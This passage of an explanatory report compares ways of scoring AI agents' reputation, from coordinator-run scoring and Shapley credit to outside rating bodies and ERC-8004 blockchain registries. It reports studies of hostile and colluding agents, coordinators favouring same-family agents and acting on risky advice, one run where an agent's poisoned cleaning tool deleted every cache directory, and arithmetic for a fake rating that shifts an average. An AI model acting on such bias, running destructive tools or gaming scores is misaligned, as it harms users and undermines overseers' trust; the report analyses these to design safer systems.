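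According to the MiniRep paper, the usual feedback is missing when agents answer jointly. A customer can rate a seller on what arrives, but when agents' answers are combined, nobody sees what each agent contributed. MiniRep therefore examines every answer before using the agent's record. It checks how far the answer agrees with the others, uses a small language model to judge whether it looks correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. It then adjusts the agent's historical weight and picks seven of the ten answers to combine. It also limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model.

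With three hostile agents out of ten, MiniRep got 61.95 per cent of competition maths problems right, compared with 54.37 per cent for the Beta method, the best alternative. Its lead on programming under attack was only 0.23 percentage points, and without an attack it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. In eight programming tests where hostile agents first built up good records, it beat the best rival five times, by one to three points, and tied twice. Zhang and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They compared whole systems, so the maths result supports combining the record with current checks but doesn't show how much the record added.

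A coordinator can sometimes get useful information from an agent that is usually wrong. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a method that estimates each agent's reliability and treats such an agent's vote as evidence for the other answers. When one of three agents was corrupt, its estimated reliability was about 0.18, while the other two were at about 0.65. When two were corrupt, the estimate for the honest agent fell to 0.55, partly because that agent had picked up errors from the corrupt ones.

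### Choosing who gets the next task

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, use reputation to hand out work. For each task, their coordinator calculates every agent's suitability:

suitability = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L

M is the match between the agent's listed skills and the task, ρ is its reputation, and L is its current workload. All three range from 0 to 1, and the weights λ sum to 1. The coordinator picks an agent at random, with a higher probability for more suitable agents. Afterwards, software checks the result and GPT-4o rates its quality. The agent's reputation moves part of the way towards its performance on the latest job, less deductions for its lifetime failure rate and recent irregularities.

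In simulations with 19 agents and 150 tasks, matching agents to tasks by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.07 per cent. Adding reputation raised it to 90.40, but results varied by about two points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The full system, which also managed workloads, paid incentives and watched for anomalies, reached 93.33.

The formula may explain why reputation mattered so little. An agent's odds of getting a task are proportional to e raised to the power of its suitability, and suitability can differ by at most 1 between two agents, so the best agent is never more than about 2.7 times as likely to get a task as the worst. If the three weights are equal, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 is only 14 per cent more likely to get a task than one with 0.5, when both match the task perfectly and are equally busy. The formula does have an advantage over the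 strict filter in Cairn's simulations, because doubtful agents still get some work, which keeps their scores up to date.

### Dividing the credit for joint work

The standard way to calculate contribution credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Suppose Agent B would score 60 points for a contract it translated alone. The terminology agent it hired would score 20 alone, and together they score 100. If Agent B starts, it brings 60 points and the terminology agent adds 40. If the terminology agent starts, it brings 20 and Agent B adds 80. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

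- Agent B: (60 + 80) / 2 = 70
- Terminology agent: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses this calculation to share rewards between two agents built on language models. With more agents, the average covers every possible order. The shares always add up to the whole result, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, and two agents that add the same amount get equal shares (*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, 2025). Shares can also be negative, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses negative shares to identify agents that made the joint result worse.

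Shapley values are hard to calculate because the coordinator has to know what every possible group of agents would have achieved. Five agents can form 31 groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. If the agents talk to each other, the coordinator also has to run each smaller team from scratch. It cannot just delete one agent's answer, because the others might have written something different without it. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore calculated Shapley values only for agents that worked separately, and relied on the judge's estimates for the rest.

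A method that takes less computation is to compare the result with and without each agent, which needs only one extra evaluation per agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this method to train teams of agents. In the contract example, Agent B would get 80 points (100 minus 20) and the terminology agent 40 (100 minus 60), which adds up to 120 when there are only 100 to share. The method can also give too little credit. If two agents each find the same mistranslated clause, removing only one of them would leave the result just as good, so neither gets any credit.

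Agents can also settle the shares between themselves. *Shapley-Coop* has them communicate, estimate their contributions and bargain, because an agent often can't see what its work will eventually be worth. The risk is that an agent's share may then reflect how well it bargains.

### Scoring by peers

A group can also do without a coordinator and let its members score one another. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RepuNet, built for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some of the agents favoured the group's interests and others their own. After two agents meet, each writes a short opinion of the other with a score from −1 to 1, updates its idea of how others see it, and decides whether to deal with the same partner again. It may also gossip about the encounter to a third agent. The language model combines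 evidence by reading its old opinion and the new information and writing a new opinion, without using a formula.

Ren and colleagues tried this in three situations where selfish behaviour pays. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme, and the third was an investment that the recipient could refuse to share as agreed. The table shows the average rate of cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

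| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputation only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip only | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain came from reputation, and gossip added only a few points. One reason may be that the agents were too polite. About 90 per cent of gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it gave little warning about bad partners.

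These results are strong, but they concern an agent's willingness to cooperate, and a cooperative translator may still be bad at Portuguese. To judge quality, peers need to know how to do the work themselves. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent solves the problem itself before rating another's answer, and it ignores how confident the other agent claims to be. This avoids relying on one judge, but every rater has to repeat the task, which would be a lot of work for a forty-page contract.

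Peers can collude too. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a system that updates its trust in each agent based on that agent's behaviour and has expert agents vote on suspicious ones. According to the paper, a coordinated group could defeat the vote if it dominated one field of expertise. The system still needs a central coordinator, so peer voting does not always replace one.

### Can a coordinator judge fairly?

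Language models seem able to learn from the kind of history a coordinator collects. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could use past interactions to pick out the most reliable of four peers. Most did so over 90 per cent of the time on a broad test of knowledge. On harder science questions, the strongest models stayed above 85 per cent, while small ones scored 40 to 52.5 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

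In practice, though, a coordinator may pay more attention to an agent's name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested 16 agent systems, including some built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each coordinator could consult four agents, one of which had a risky goal. In some tasks the researchers changed an agent's label but not its underlying model. When they swapped the labels that showed which agents belonged to the coordinator's own model family, the coordinator obtained the risky agent's response nearly three times as often.

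When another agent contradicted the risky advice, the coordinator still acted on it in 72.0 per cent of cases on average. When the coordinator had consulted all four agents, a safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the coordinator gave the job to an outside model labelled as belonging to the coordinator's own model family. That model ran a poisoned cleaning tool, which deleted every cache directory. Another agent checked the work only afterwards. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently, which suggests that a coordinator should grade work without knowing who did it.

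Hiding names may not be enough if the judge favours a style of writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that language-model judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, its length or its tone, and that they can also favour their own output (self-preference). If the importer's coordinator and one of its translators ran on the same model, that translator's score might rise for reasons unrelated to the contract.

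Self-preference is hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. High scores from a coordinator for its own model family therefore don't prove bias. An independent quality check, such as a test suite for code, can distinguish bias from better work. For a translation, the importer would probably need a bilingual human to grade a sample.

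The coordinator also has a conflict of interest, because it grades the results of its own assignments. If it sends a patent to a translator who specialises in leases and the work is poor, the coordinator and the translator are both at fault. In DART's formulas, a poor match between skills and task lowers the agent's performance score, even though the coordinator made the match. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the planning agent a share of its workers' average credit, but counts a worker that did harm as zero. A harmful assignment therefore lowers the planner's credit no more than a useless one. A fairer record would include who chose the agent for each task and what the coordinator then knew about its skills.

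### Limits on one supervisor

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a coordinator may run short of computing power or respond too slowly as its team grows. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar problem with only five agents. Accuracy stopped improving once the agents had six communication links, and fell when they had more than seven. Longer discussions also produced longer logs. The system had to compress these before the judge could read them, which could remove details the judge needed to assign credit.

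A coordinator is a more serious single point of failure when it also keeps the scores. If it goes offline, work assignments and record updates both stop. An attacker who takes it over can lower the standing of honest agents and raise that of hostile ones through updates that look ordinary. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that the coordinator is trustworthy, so their results don't cover this case. A person with the power to overrule the coordinator could reverse a bad decision if someone noticed it.

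Splitting the coordinator's duties would limit the damage. *Trust-as-a-Service* (2026) has a central server monitor agents, store their performance history and evaluate them, while the agent that owns the task chooses its collaborators. The task owner therefore doesn't score the agents it chose, although all the agents still depend on the server. DART stores its scores on a blockchain, so they could remain available if the coordinator failed, but they would still contain the coordinator's mistakes.

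Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing central assignment with a market in which agents bid for tasks. If an agent defaults, the task goes back to auction and the defaulter may have to pay any increase in price. A contract can also name a backup agent in advance. These rules let work continue without a coordinator, but each buyer sees only its own part of the record. The market also needs safeguards such as waiting periods, because a task could otherwise pass repeatedly between barely qualified agents.

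### Reports from further down the chain

A coordinator does not see all the work if its agents hire others. When the importer's agent hires Agent B and Agent B hires the terminology agent, the importer's agent has no contract with the terminology agent. It may not know that agent exists, because Agent B may keep its suppliers private. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose delegated monitoring. Agent B monitors the terminology agent, writes a short report with a quality score and the resources used, signs it, and sends it to the importer's agent. The importer's agent checks how well Agent B monitors the terminology agent instead of checking the terminology agent's work directly.

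Even with a signed report, the importer's agent has to trust that Agent B examined the work, knows enough to recognise a mistake, and reported what it found. Honesty is the weakest of these assumptions, because Agent B chose the supplier and an unfavourable report would reflect badly on its own work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify Agent B's monitoring process. A certificate could show that Agent B can check terminology, but not that it did so for this contract.

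Longer chains make the problem worse. If each agent in a chain passes on a correct report 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a report passed through three agents will be correct only about 73 per cent of the time. The importer's agent could ask to see the underlying work for a few randomly chosen jobs and compare it with Agent B's reports. This would give it some evidence of Agent B's honesty as a monitor, which it could record separately from the quality of Agent B's translations.

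## What happens when an outside rating body issues the scores?

Agent B has a reason to overrate the supplier it hired, as does a coordinating agent judging its own choices. An outside rating body takes no part in the job, so it has neither motive. It can also collect evidence from buyers who will never meet one another. But if a translator reverses a liability clause, the rating body can only publish a bad score. It cannot make the translator repay the importer.

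### Judges without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, studied how a record keeper with little power can still keep strangers honest. Their example was the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries, where merchants brought samples and often promised to deliver the goods later. A merchant who sent poor cloth could skip the next fair and stay out of reach of any judge there.

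They treat each sale as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest merchants earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. Suppose at first that everyone hears about every sale. Whoever trades with the cheat next will cheat him in return, and he has to put up with it before others deal honestly with him again. Cheating then gains him α − 1 today and costs him 1 + β at his next sale. Honesty pays if both of these hold:

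- δ ≥ (α − 1) / (1 + β)
- δ ≥ β / (1 + β)

Here δ is the value to a merchant today of one unit of profit at his next sale, and it is close to 1 if he trades often. When the condition with β in the numerator holds, he does better to accept the punishment than to cheat again. If cheating earns 2 and the victim loses 1, both fractions are one half, and a regular trader's δ would easily exceed that even if he never met the same partner twice.

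In a large community, though, it would cost too much to keep everyone informed about everyone else. The judge in the model makes do with far less information:

1. Before a sale, each merchant pays the judge to look up whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. If neither has, they trade honestly.
3. If one of them cheats anyway, the victim can bring a case, and the judge awards damages.
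4. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the debt, and merchants who look him up later will not deal honestly with him.

A cheat pays the damages if his future trade is worth more to him than the damages. But looking people up costs money and mostly benefits other merchants. In the model, merchants have a reason to do it because they can bring a case only if they enquired beforehand. The enquiry fee works like an insurance premium and gives the judge an income even when there are no disputes. The arrangement works as long as enquiries, evidence, hearings and payments are cheap compared with the profits from trade.

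The judge's record contains much less information than the scores described so far. It lists only unpaid judgments, so a merchant who cheated and then paid has a clean record. That is enough to deter cheating, but it would not help the importer choose between two honest translators of different ability. The judge must also be able to recognise bad goods, which for a contract means finding someone who reads Portuguese.

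In the basic model the judge is passive and honest. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can also survive some cases where the judge threatens to give an honest merchant a bad record unless he pays a bribe, but they do not claim to have covered every form of bribery and extortion. A judge who drives merchants away loses their enquiry fees. That restrains a rating body less if it has no rivals, because its customers have nowhere else to ask.

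Historians have challenged the example. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) presents the objection that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each one. In a survey of economic history, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the wider view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones. The model's logic does not depend on who employs the judge, and Milgrom and colleagues allowed that he might be a local official. But if the objection is right, the fairs are poor evidence that a private rating body can work without the backing of public courts.

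### A credit bureau for agents

Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) sets out the fullest current design for bodies that rate agents. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is Hood's proposal for how agents should communicate. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Version 02 came out in June 2026 and version 03 on 30 October. No standards body has adopted it. Hood says existing software already applies some of the identity rules, but reports no trial of the scores.

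The outside rating body would be modelled on credit bureaus such as Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, which collect payment histories from many lenders, run them through a proprietary formula and supply the result to whoever is deciding on a loan. Hood would standardise the identifiers, the evidence and the format of the score, while each rating body would keep its formula as its intellectual property. Hood invites the existing bureaus to join and says they could do so without installing AGTP.

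The design records identity and conduct separately. An agent in Tier 1 has verified its identity, for instance by proving that it controls an internet domain. In Tier 2, an organisation has claimed the agent without cryptographic proof, and the agent's identity document must carry a warning. Tier 3 is for experiments. The trust score, from 0 to 1, describes how the agent has behaved. A Tier 1 agent may score 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent 0.85. The importer could probably trace a Tier 1 translator if something went wrong, but it could not use the tier to judge how well the translator knows Portuguese.

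New agents should start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60. The format has no overall confidence figure, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a new agent from one with a long, mixed record.

A rating body can also publish the parts that make up a score, which Hood calls dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Hood's example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | How well the agent has proved its identity | 0.95 |
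| Attestation | Evidence about what software ran | 0.80 |
| Behavioural history | Broken limits, length of service and similar records | 0.70 |
| Peer reputation | Reports from other agents and authorities | No value yet |
| Compliance | Cooperation with audits and policy | 0.85 |
| Overall score | | 0.78 |

The plain average of the four values is 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78. The two can differ because each rating body chooses its own weights, and a buyer cannot tell from the table what lowered the score.

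These dimensions barely measure the quality of an agent's work, so a translation agent that always stays within its permissions could score well even if it translates badly. Behavioural history counts how often an agent exceeded its permissions or its budget, and whether it escalated decisions correctly. Only one item, rejected confirmations on earlier delegated tasks, comes close to a customer's opinion. Customers' reports would fit naturally under peer reputation, but Hood has so far only reserved the name.

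Hood recommends that rating bodies combine at least three dimensions and let a very low value for identity or attestation drag down the whole score. Hood also recommends that they rely mainly on observed behaviour, because a score for obeying the rating body's own policies shows only whether that body trusts the agent, and that they publish a description of their method, including the weights. This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with treating the formula as a trade secret, and a rating body could ignore it without breaking the rules.

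### How old can a score be?

A signature ties each score to the time when the rating body computed it, so nobody can put a new date on an old score. Hood recommends these maximum ages:

| What the buyer wants the agent to do | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Look something up | 24 hours |
| Run a task that changes nothing outside | 1 hour |
| Run a task that changes outside records | 5 minutes |
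| Take on extra authority | 1 minute |
| Make a purchase or financial transaction | 30 seconds |

Buyers may set other limits. Hood's June version told them to reject a score without a timestamp. The October version tells them in that case to treat the agent as having no score, though its proof of identity remains valid.

The age limits are hard to reconcile with Hood's advice to rating bodies. For agents that handle purchases, Hood wants a new score at least every five minutes. If a body issued scores exactly that often, its latest score would be within the 30-second limit for payments only a tenth of the time. Hood also says that most scores should be within the age limits when buyers use them, which for payments would require a new score more than once a minute. If the rating body went offline for a minute, no buyer following the 30-second limit could use its scores for payments.

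A score with a recent timestamp may also rest on old evidence. A rating body could recompute Agent B's score from its forty jobs twice a minute for a month and learn nothing new. Short limits let buyers learn of sudden events, such as a suspension, almost at once, but they don't help with a mistranslation that no one has found yet.

A signature does not help if an attacker takes over the rating body. Hood acknowledges that the attacker could then issue any score for any agent under that body's authority, and that the protocol cannot prevent this. A dishonest judge poses the same problem. The suggested remedies are to compare scores from independent bodies, record issued scores in a public log and have outsiders govern the rating bodies. A buyer can also accept scores only from rating bodies on its own list, but it needs some way to choose them.

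### A published formula

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), by contrast, publishes its formula in full. It is another individual Internet-Draft that no standards body has adopted, and its latest version is from 4 September 2026. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company that issues the certificate in the draft's example. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and uses the last 90 days of browser tasks, in which an agent operates websites, and paid jobs. For each kind of activity, the success rate is the share of attempts that ended well.

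- Browser points = 400 × success rate × (number of tasks / 100)
- Payment points = 600 × success rate × (number of jobs / 50)

Neither fraction in brackets can exceed 1, and the scorer rounds each result down. Stone's sample agent completed 76 of 80 browser tasks and 38 of 40 paid jobs, so both success rates are 0.95 and both fractions are 0.8. It gets 304 points for browsing and 456 for payments, which add up to 760. Stone's sample certificate shows 759 because it gives the payment points as 455 in one place and 456 in another. Anyone with the formula can find this trivial error, but readers have no formula for checking Hood's 0.78.

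The published formula also reveals a more serious flaw. Below the caps, the number of jobs cancels out. An agent with 38 successes in 40 jobs gets 600 × (38/40) × (40/50), which is the same as 600 × 38/50. Each successful job is worth 12 points, and failures cost nothing:

| Paid jobs | Successful | Success rate | Payment points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 100% | 456 |
| 40 | 38 | 95% | 456 |
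| 50 | 38 | 76% | 456 |
| 100 | 76 | 76% | 456 |
| 100 | 98 | 98% | 588 |

The formula stops an agent with one lucky success from outranking an agent with a long record, as Stone intended. But an agent that fails one job in four can score the same as a specialist that never fails, if it takes on more jobs. Above 50 jobs, only the success rate counts.

The result is even worse for the importer. Suppose all the translators' jobs fell within the last 90 days. Agent B, with 36 good jobs out of 40, would get 432 payment points. Agent A, with 2,970 good product descriptions out of 3,000, would get 594. Neither does browser tasks, so neither could score above 600. The lowest approved tier, STANDARD, requires 700 points and at least 50 browser tasks. Even an excellent legal translator that does no browser tasks would therefore get the label NONE, which Stone defines as "Unproven, unreliable, or new."

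Stone lists several limits, including that the score does not measure honesty, breadth of skill or safety. It also names choosing easy tasks and controlling the buyer accounts as known ways to cheat. The March version signed certificates with a secret key that was also needed to check them, so anyone who could check a certificate could also forge one. The September version fixes this by signing with a private key and checking with a public one.

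### Secret tests and secret judges

*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes adding a safety score. The rating body would send agents harmful requests (canary prompts) in sessions separate from paid work and record whether they refused. Software would settle the clear cases by matching patterns in the answers. At least three language models would vote on the rest, and the rating body would keep the models' names secret and rotate the models every quarter. An agent's operator could ask for a human review within seven days. The first appeal would be free, and further ones would cost $50 each.

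The rating body keeps the prompts and judges secret because an operator who knew them could train an agent to pass. This secrecy also means that operators have to trust the rating body's account of a failed test. An advisory board of researchers and agent operators would review the prompts and disputes, with a SwarmSync employee as a non-voting observer.

The worked example in this draft contains a larger mistake. The example weights twelve tests by how much harm a failure could do, and the agent earns 9 weighted points. Stone divides by 12, the number of tests, and gets a safety score of 75. The stated rule is to divide by the sum of the weights, 10.1, which gives 89. The top tier requires a safety score of at least 80, which the agent reaches only under the stated rule.

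Nobody yet knows whether the tests predict how agents behave in real use. Stone states the assumption that agents with higher safety scores will have fewer real incidents, and proposes to review all the prompts if the scores explain less than 30 per cent of the variation after 90 days. This is a sensible check, and Hood's design has no equivalent. *ATTP* (2026), a separate Internet-Draft, proposes a public service for looking up an agent's trust score, so buyers may eventually have to choose between several incompatible scores.

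### Registries already in operation

Existing registries mostly offer checks on identity or security. In April 2026, SecureAuth (2026), which sells identity-security software, opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public. It covers AI agents that businesses commonly use and gives each one a trust score, identity information and advice on safe deployment. The company describes the registry as free, vendor-neutral, objective and the first of its kind, but its announcement includes neither a formula for the score nor any evidence that agents with high scores cause fewer incidents.

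A security team could use such a registry to decide whether staff may install a particular assistant. The registry is closer to a set of product reviews than to a record of conduct, so the importer could not use it to find out how three small translation agents had treated their last hundred customers.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) deals with identity. The domain name seller GoDaddy was running it before the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service as an open standard. According to It's FOSS, an agent gets a name that includes its version number, and receives a certificate once its operator passes the same domain checks that a website goes through. An append-only log records every registration, renewal and revocation, and a buyer can check those records without a live connection to the registry.

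Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, illustrates the benefit of ANS with a purchasing agent that a company uses to compare suppliers. One supplier quietly buys the agent, keeps its name and adjusts it to favour the supplier's own products. Sine, a GoDaddy executive, says that ANS lets businesses see whether an agent's owner or software has changed. If ANS works as described, it would help anyone who keeps conduct scores, because a score earned under an agent's old owner may not apply under the new one. But the certificate does not rate the agent's work.

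TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports that agents in GoDaddy's registry earn an "ANS-verified" badge. A hurried buyer could easily mistake this proof of domain ownership for a mark of quality, but a fraudulent translator can own a domain too.

Riley favours approved lists because he doubts that anyone can build filters good enough to catch every harmful program. His organisation designed its Data Trust Registry for services that move personal data between companies. A list works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has an acceptable privacy policy. But it cannot rank the companies on it, and it excludes newcomers until its keeper has examined them.

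### Who pays the rating body?

Hood's comparison with credit bureaus leaves out how the rating body is paid. Bureaus that score consumers earn much of their income from lenders, who lose money if the scores are too generous. Agencies that rate bonds, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, mostly charge the company that issues the bond, so an agency that gives harsh ratings risks losing the customer. Finance calls this arrangement "issuer-pays", although in Hood's specification the "issuer" is the rating body.

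There is good evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974, when Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's already charged issuers. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave the bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest. A general improvement in the bonds cannot easily explain the result, because both agencies were rating the same ones.

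Hood does not say who should pay for the scores, but the design makes it hard to charge buyers because the score sits inside the agent's own identity document, where any buyer can read it for free. The obvious customer is then the agent's owner, who wants a high score. The medieval judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model avoided this problem because merchants who did not pay for an enquiry lost the right to bring a case. A rating body for agents could do the same by offering compensation or a hearing only to buyers who had paid to check the score, but Hood's specification provides for neither.

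Other sponsors have their own interests. In Stone's design, the marketplace takes a fee when it releases payment for a completed job, so if it also computes the scores, it profits when they make buyers confident enough to go ahead. SecureAuth may have the opposite incentive, because it sells protection against risky agents and gains customers when agents look risky. None of this shows that either company's scores are biased, but a company that offers free scores still has to earn money from them in some other way.

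### Do competing rating bodies correct one another?

If one rating body makes a mistake, another might catch it. Hood expects that agents will have scores from several providers, and that buyers will choose which ones to believe. This works if the providers collect different evidence. If they all buy the same transaction records, or use the same language model to judge the work, they will make the same mistakes.

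The agent's owner can also get scores from several rating bodies and show buyers only the highest. This practice, called ratings shopping, inflates scores even when every rating body is honest. Suppose a translation agent deserves 0.70, and three bodies each estimate its score independently, with no bias and a typical error of 0.10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the three scores will average about 0.78. With ten bodies, it will average about 0.85. A buyer who saw all the scores could take their mean, which would be unbiased and would become more accurate as more bodies were added.

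In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of this effect, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little from shopping. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so shopping inflates the published ratings. By the same reasoning, shopping should be a minor problem for agents whose code is checked against a good test suite, but a serious one for agents that translate contracts.

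Evidence from bond markets suggests that the effect of a new rating agency depends on who pays it. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, a third large agency that charges issuers, grew, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors, began to cover that company. These findings may not carry over fully to software agents, because an agent that completes hundreds of jobs a week may expose an inflated score sooner than a bond that takes years to default. Still, adding a rating body that buyers pay looks more useful than adding another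 that sellers pay.

Hood's specification does not yet support scores from an outside rating body. The agent's identity document has space for one score, signed by the authority that issued the document, and buyers must not rely on scores that reach them in any other way. Hood plans a separate document for sending a score on its own and a method for combining scores from several bodies, but has written neither. Until then, an owner who dislikes a score could register the agent with a more generous authority, and a buyer who accepts both authorities would see only the new score.

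## Does a public blockchain remove the need for a trusted record keeper?

On a public blockchain, an agent's old record would stay where anyone could find it, even if its owner switched to a more generous rating body. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and check, so no single operator can quietly remove an entry. ERC-8004, the standard for agent registries, has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base networks since early February.

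### Three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, each of them a program that runs on the blockchain.

The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and issues its owner a token, which the owner can sell or give away. The token links to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, description and services. The Reputation Registry holds customers' feedback.

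The Validation Registry would hold independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own deposit at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. These checks would be the strongest evidence in the system, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of this registry on any of the three networks up to 13 May 2026. In practice, ERC-8004 has so far only registered names and collected feedback.

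To rate Agent B, the importer's buying agent writes a number to the Reputation Registry, with up to two tags, such as "quality", that show what the number measures. Any longer review goes in a file stored elsewhere, because space on a blockchain is expensive. The blockchain keeps only the file's address and its hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from the file's contents. If someone has edited the file, the recomputed hash won't match the one on the blockchain.

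*SoK* (2026), a survey of the infrastructure for agent commerce, reports that 198 of the 223 feedback files that could be retrieved matched their hashes, so they were intact. Eight of the other 25 matched a different type of hash from the one the standard requires, which suggests a software mistake rather than tampering.

A hash cannot bring back a missing file, though. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on that network. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a registration file, but only 72 links led to a file that software could read. Two of those 72 files had disappeared by the time Liu tried to archive them.

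Another problem is that an agent's token can be sold. Feedback is tied to the agent's number, so anyone who bought Agent B's token would also get its ratings. Someone who checked only the score would not learn of the sale, though the ledger would record it.

### Who may leave feedback?

The rules for reviewers have become much looser since the first draft. De Rossi and colleagues originally required an agent to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to that draft, authorisation only partly prevents spam, because an agent can authorise fake customers.

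The version that went live has neither rule. Authorisation could also have hurt honest customers, because an agent could have withheld it from anyone likely to complain. Without it, anyone can complain, including people who were never customers.

The one remaining restriction is that the registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner or an operator the owner has authorised. But it identifies them only by wallet address. Agent A's owner can open a second wallet in seconds without showing identification, send it a few cents for the transaction fee, and rate Agent A from there. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between protocol identity, which ERC-8004 provides on the blockchain, and economic identity, which it does not.

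The owner could also transfer the agent's token to a second wallet and then rate the agent from the first. Liu found one rating from a wallet that owned the rated agent when Liu collected the data. The registry should block owners from rating their own agents, so the wallet may have acquired the agent after rating it.

### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on the three networks, from launch to 13 May 2026.

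| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a registration file. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC. Some of the bulk registration is innocent, because platforms register identities and then hand them out. One account on Base, which the researchers associate with a platform called Nookplot, had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are offering services.

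To decide whether the feedback could support a usable score, Xiong and colleagues set four conditions:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move the score wherever an attacker likes.
- Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating the score costs more than an attacker could gain from it.

They conclude that a plain average of the registry's feedback meets none of them.

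### Ratings on different scales

The registry accepts almost any number. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* for developers shows how to record a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560. The registry stores both as 560 and only the tags distinguish them, so a program that ignored the tags would average response times with revenue.

This already happens on Base, where Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. The designers deliberately let developers record whatever mattered to them, and expected readers to select one tag at a time.

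Selecting one tag helps only if everyone uses it the same way. On Ethereum, half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, but a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently rated out of five and others out of a hundred, so the importer could not tell whether a 4 for Agent B was a good rating or a very bad one.

Scores also differ between networks. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but the same agents' scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated. Agents could therefore shop between networks for better ratings.

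### How one rating can move an average

Suppose Agent B has ten ratings that average 80, and buyers look for at least 90. Its owner can work out the single fake rating that would bring the average to that target:

fake rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

Here n is the number of existing ratings. For Agent B, the result is 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. The registry accepts this rating because its only limit is a number with 38 zeros.

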